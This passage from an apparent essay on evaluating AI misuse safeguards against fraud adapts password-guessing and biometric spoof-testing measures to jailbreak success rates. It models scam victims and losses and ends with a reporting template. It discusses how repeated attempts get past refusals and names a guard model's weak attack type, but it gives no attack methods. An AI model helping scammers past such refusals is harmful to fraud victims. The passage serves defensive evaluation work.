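With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to guess which combination of age, income and habits makes people most susceptible. But the method can only use recorded attributes. If loneliness makes people susceptible and the data don't include it, lonely people get the same predicted risk as others of their age and income, and the estimated risk for the most susceptible share will be too low. Sending each person several messages helps, because repeated results are evidence of that person's own susceptibility.

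### Ten guesses per account

Password researchers have already had to choose a measure when some targets are far weaker than others. In *The science of guessing* (2012), Bonneau analysed the passwords of nearly 70 million Yahoo users, scrambled to show only how many people shared each one.

Earlier researchers often used the average number of guesses an attacker needs per account. With data from RockYou, a gaming website that leaked 32 million passwords, Bonneau shows how badly this average can mislead. A little over twenty users seem to have chosen long random strings. Those passwords alone raise the average to a number with 32 digits, although they did not protect the other accounts.

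Bonneau therefore asks what share of accounts an attacker can break with a fixed number of guesses per account, and how many guesses per account the attacker needs to break a given share. The attacker tries the most common password on every account, then the second most common, and so on. At Yahoo, one guess per account would have broken 1.1% of accounts. The measured figures imply that ten guesses would have broken about 1.8%, although Bonneau's rule of thumb is around 1%. According to a fitted curve, breaking half of the accounts would have taken about two million guesses per account.

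These figures apply to different attackers. A website might allow about ten guesses before it locks an account, while only someone who has stolen the password database can make millions. Similarly, an evaluation of an AI system needs to distinguish a scammer whose account will soon be closed from one who runs an open-weight model at home.

The average number of attempts is just as misleading for jailbreaks. If elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with α of 1 or less, the average number of attempts to the first success is infinite, because too many requests have a success probability near zero. The two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini compared earlier had fitted α values of 0.37 and 0.16. An evaluator should instead report how many attempts it takes to succeed on 10% or 50% of requests, and how many requests had not yet succeeded when the test stopped.

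Bonneau also compared groups of users. The figures below follow from the published estimates.

| Group | Accounts broken by ten guesses each |
|---|---|
| All users | 1.8% |
| Aged 13 to 24 | 2.4% |
| Aged 55 and over | 1.1% |
| Indonesian speakers | 4.2% |
| Changed their password at least five times | 0.5% |

Older users did better than younger ones, but Bonneau stresses that every group was vulnerable, including people who had stored a payment card.

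In fraud, the most susceptible people are rare, so measuring their risk takes a larger sample than measuring the average. The opposite is true of passwords, because the weakest are also the most common. About 16,000 accounts are enough to estimate fairly precisely the share of accounts that one guess each would break. Even 70 million accounts weren't enough to estimate the average number of guesses needed, because 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else in the data had.

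### The worst type of attack

Fingerprint scanners and face recognition systems have to detect fakes as well as recognise their owners. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), has testers rate each type of fake separately. Fake fingers made in the same way from the same material count as one type. The standard also defines an error rate for the most successful type available to an attacker with a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

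An example in the standard compares two systems, each tested with ten types of fake. The first detects 90% of the attacks overall, catching every attack of nine types but none of the tenth. The second detects 85% of every type. For security, the standard rates the first system as worse, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can always get in. If something else kept attackers from using that type, the first system would be better.

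The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about either system tries a different type each time, and attempts on the second system are independent. With one attempt, the chance of success is 10% against the first system and 15% against the second. With seven attempts, it is 70% against the first and 68% against the second. With ten, the attacker is certain to beat the first system and has an 80% chance against the second. The system with the better average is therefore worse against this attacker if they can try at least seven times.

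The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, sets a pass mark for each type of attack. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers fourteen types of fake, none of which may succeed more than 15% or 7% of the time, depending on the level of certification. Systems that compare a selfie with an identity document must keep the success rate of each type to at most 7% and the rate for all attacks together below 4%.

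Both limits are useful because a system can meet one and fail the other. If each type of fake gets the same number of attempts, a system that one type beats half the time and the others never beat has an overall rate of 3.6%, so it meets the overall limit but fails the limit by type. A system that every type beats 6% of the time fails the overall limit but meets the limit by type. If a misuse evaluation used such a rule, Llama Guard 3 would fail on romance-baiting no matter how many tax scams it caught.

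The FIDO Alliance also limits how often a system may reject its rightful user, and offers an optional test of whether it rejects people of a particular age, gender or skin tone too often. Document checks must stop after five tries. At a success rate of 7%, five independent tries would still give an attacker about a 30% chance of success, so the pass mark and the limit on tries have to be considered together.

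ISO/IEC also defines a combined score, which adds the share of attacks accepted to the share of rightful users rejected. This stops a system from scoring well by rejecting everybody. But it treats both errors as equally serious, which can give odd results for misuse safeguards. In the earlier example of fraud educators, the original model scores 12 (10% of scammers' requests answered plus 2% of legitimate ones refused). The stricter version scores 11 (1% plus 10%), so it looks slightly better, although it might prevent no scams. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

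The worst type in a test may not be the worst type that exists. According to the standard, testers could easily define tens of thousands of types of fake finger, error rates don't carry over to new materials, and a more skilled tester may do better with the same material. An evaluation should therefore name the types tested and describe the testers.

### From requests to victims

None of these rates says how many people lose money. For that, an evaluator has to multiply along the whole chain:

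victims = requests × share that pass × people per text × share delivered × average susceptibility

Suppose scammers send an AI system 100,000 requests for scam texts a month, and 1% get past its safeguards. They send each of the 1,000 resulting texts to 5,000 people, and filters let through 5% of these five million messages, or 250,000. Of the people who receive them, 99% are ordinary people who lose money with probability 0.0001, and 1% are susceptible people who lose money with probability 0.01. These probabilities are much lower than those in the population used so far. They average about one success in 5,000 deliveries, which is below the rough ceiling of one in 2,500 from Gallup's survey.

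The expected number of victims is 250,000 × (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01), or about 50 a month. Half of them come from the susceptible 1%. If an ordinary victim loses $500 and a susceptible one $5,000, the expected loss is about $137,000, of which 91% falls on susceptible people.

The mean of the worst share is 1% for the most susceptible 1% of people and 0.11% for the most susceptible 10%. Li and colleagues also reverse this measure by setting the highest acceptable average and finding the smallest share of the most susceptible people that meets it. If an average of 0.1% were acceptable, that share would be 11%, meaning that no group making up at least 11% of the population has a higher average. A warning that halved susceptible people's risk would reduce the share to 5.4%. This version suits evaluators who can more easily agree on a tolerable risk than on a percentile.

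The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Victims per month | Losses per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $137,000 |
| Model refuses 99.9%, and each text still goes to 5,000 people | 5 | $14,000 |
| Model refuses 99.9%, and each text goes to 50,000 people | 50 | $137,000 |
| Filters let through 2.5% of messages | 25 | $69,000 |
| A warning halves the risk of ordinary people | 37 | $131,000 |
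| A warning halves the risk of susceptible people | 37 | $75,000 |
| 20% of recipients are susceptible | 520 | $2.5 million |

The two warnings prevent the same number of victims, but the one for susceptible people saves ten times as much money. Better lists increase harm by more than any safeguard in the table reduces it. If scammers could write only to susceptible people, there would be 2,500 victims a month, the upper limit given by the mean of the worst share.

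Changing one input at a time can hide how the inputs interact. When 20% of recipients are susceptible, the warning for ordinary people prevents only 10 of the 520 cases, while the warning for susceptible people prevents 250. A developer that had chosen between the warnings by counting victims when 1% of recipients were susceptible would have considered them equal.

### When better refusal changes nothing

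A tenfold improvement in refusal cuts the number of victims tenfold only if each text reaches a fixed number of people. If one criminal group instead divides a list of five million addresses among whatever texts it gets, the number of texts cancels out of the formula, and the group causes about 50 losses a month whether it has 1,000 texts, 100, or one.

Refusal reduces the harm from this group only when the group may get no text at all. If the model refused 99.999% of requests, the group would get one text on average from 100,000 requests and would have a 37% chance of getting none. This thousandfold improvement in refusal would lower the expected number of victims from 50 to about 31, a reduction of little more than a third.

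The result is very different if the requests come from 1,000 separate scammers who each send 100 requests, need one text and have their own list of 5,000 people. Raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% then cuts the share of scammers who get a text from 63% to less than 10%, and the number of people who lose money from about 32 to about five. To estimate how much harm a refusal rate prevents, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many independent groups are sending the requests and whether they share texts.

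Using fewer different texts can also make the harm vary more from month to month, because a filter may block every copy of a text or none. If scammers send 100 different texts to 50,000 people each, the average is still 50 victims a month, but the number in a single month could range from about 10 to 100, compared with 36 to 64 if each message passes or fails independently. A month with few victims would then be poor evidence that a new safeguard works.

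### Which uncertainty matters most?

An evaluator would know few of these inputs exactly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle this uncertainty. Experts give a best guess, a low value and a high value for each of four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm per success. A computer then draws a random value from each input's range, multiplies the four values together, and repeats this many times.

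The next table gives invented ranges for the scam example, with each text's reach independent of the number of texts.

| Input | Range | Victims if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 50,000 to 200,000 | 25 to 100 |
| Share that pass | 0.5% to 2% | 25 to 100 |
| People per text | 2,000 to 12,500 | 20 to 124 |
| Share delivered | 2.5% to 10% | 25 to 100 |
| Risk of ordinary people | 0.005% to 0.02% | 37 to 75 |
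| Risk of susceptible people | 0.5% to 2% | 37 to 75 |
| Share of recipients who are susceptible | 0.5% to 20% | 37 to 520 |

The estimate ranges from about one victim a month, with every input at its low value, to about 20,800, with every input at its high value. Both extremes are unlikely because seven independent inputs would rarely all be low or all be high. If each input's range is a 90% interval and its values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the monthly number of victims has a 90% chance of being between about 15 and 1,000, with a median of about 110.

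The median is higher than 50 because the middle of the range for susceptible recipients is about 3% on that scale, instead of 1%. The mean is higher still, at about 280, because a few very bad combinations pull it up. A developer that reported only the result for its best guesses would understate the expected harm more than fivefold.

The makeup of the recipients contributes most to the uncertainty. The top of the overall range is about 65 times the bottom. Finding out exactly how many people receive each text would reduce that ratio to about 43, while finding out that 1% of recipients are susceptible would reduce it to about 24. Measuring the refusal rate more precisely would narrow the range much less, although it is the easiest of the seven inputs for the developer to measure.

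This ranking depends on the range assumed for each input. If the number of people per text could be anywhere from 500 to 50,000, that input alone would move the result from 5 to 500 victims and would matter most. An evaluator should therefore say where each range comes from. For the average susceptibility, bank records are a more practical source than a direct test on people, since about 15,000 people would have to receive a message for a 95% chance of even one loss.

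In practice, the uncertainty may be spread across the inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, and found that all four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The nine human experts who assessed one of the scenarios disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. For most scenarios, the estimates came from AI models simulating experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

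The method has two weaknesses that matter for fraud. It leaves out how inputs affect one another, for example when easier success attracts more attackers. And its ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so Murray and colleagues expect it to understate the risk when a few events cause most of the harm. In Gallup's survey, a quarter of the losses accounted for most of the money lost. A report should therefore give the largest plausible losses separately.

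### After release

To keep the estimate current after release, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests repeated testing or rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For fraud, some data also has to come from outside the AI company, because its logs record requests but not recipients. Email providers could count the copies of a known text, and banks could report how many victims had paid a scammer before.

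When the estimate rises, the developer will want to know why. Suppose the number of requests doubles and the share of susceptible recipients grows from 1% to 20%, so that expected victims rise from 50 to 1,040. The extra requests multiply the number of victims by 2, and the better recipient lists multiply it by 10.4. Murray and colleagues divide the increase between the two changes by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Better lists account for 77% of the increase and extra requests for 23%, so closing more accounts would address the smaller cause.

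### A reporting template

A developer should fill in the threat, the groups to be tested and the tail measure before it sees any results, so it can't choose the ones that make its safeguards look best. The last column shows what a report on the scam example might contain, with invented test results.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who attacks, what they want and whether they can reuse it | Scammers without technical skills who want a text they can send to thousands of people |
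| Attempts allowed | Attempts per request and per account, and total volume | One answer per request, 100,000 requests a month, no limit per account |
| Group tested | Kinds of request, and which people took part or were left out | Ten kinds of scam request; adults who had paid a scammer before, none with dementia |
| Sample size | Number of tests and of separate people, with intervals, or an upper limit if nothing failed | 100 of 10,000 requests passed (0.8% to 1.2%); 30 of 3,000 people entered payment details (0.7% to 1.4%) |
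| Dependence assumed | Which attempts may succeed or fail together, including across safeguards | Requests pass independently; filters may block all copies of a text |
| Tail measure | Mean of the worst share, and worst result by attack type | 1% among the most susceptible 1%; 4% of requests for fake job offers pass |
| Expected harm | Victims and losses per period, with a range and the input that matters most | Median of 110 victims a month, 90% range 15 to 1,000; the makeup of the recipients matters most |
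| Burden on legitimate users | Harmless requests refused, or genuine payments stopped | The model refuses 2% of requests from fraud educators |
| Revision after release | Which data would change the estimate, and what result would trigger action | Bank data on repeat victims every month; new safeguards if more than 5% of recipients had paid a scammer before |
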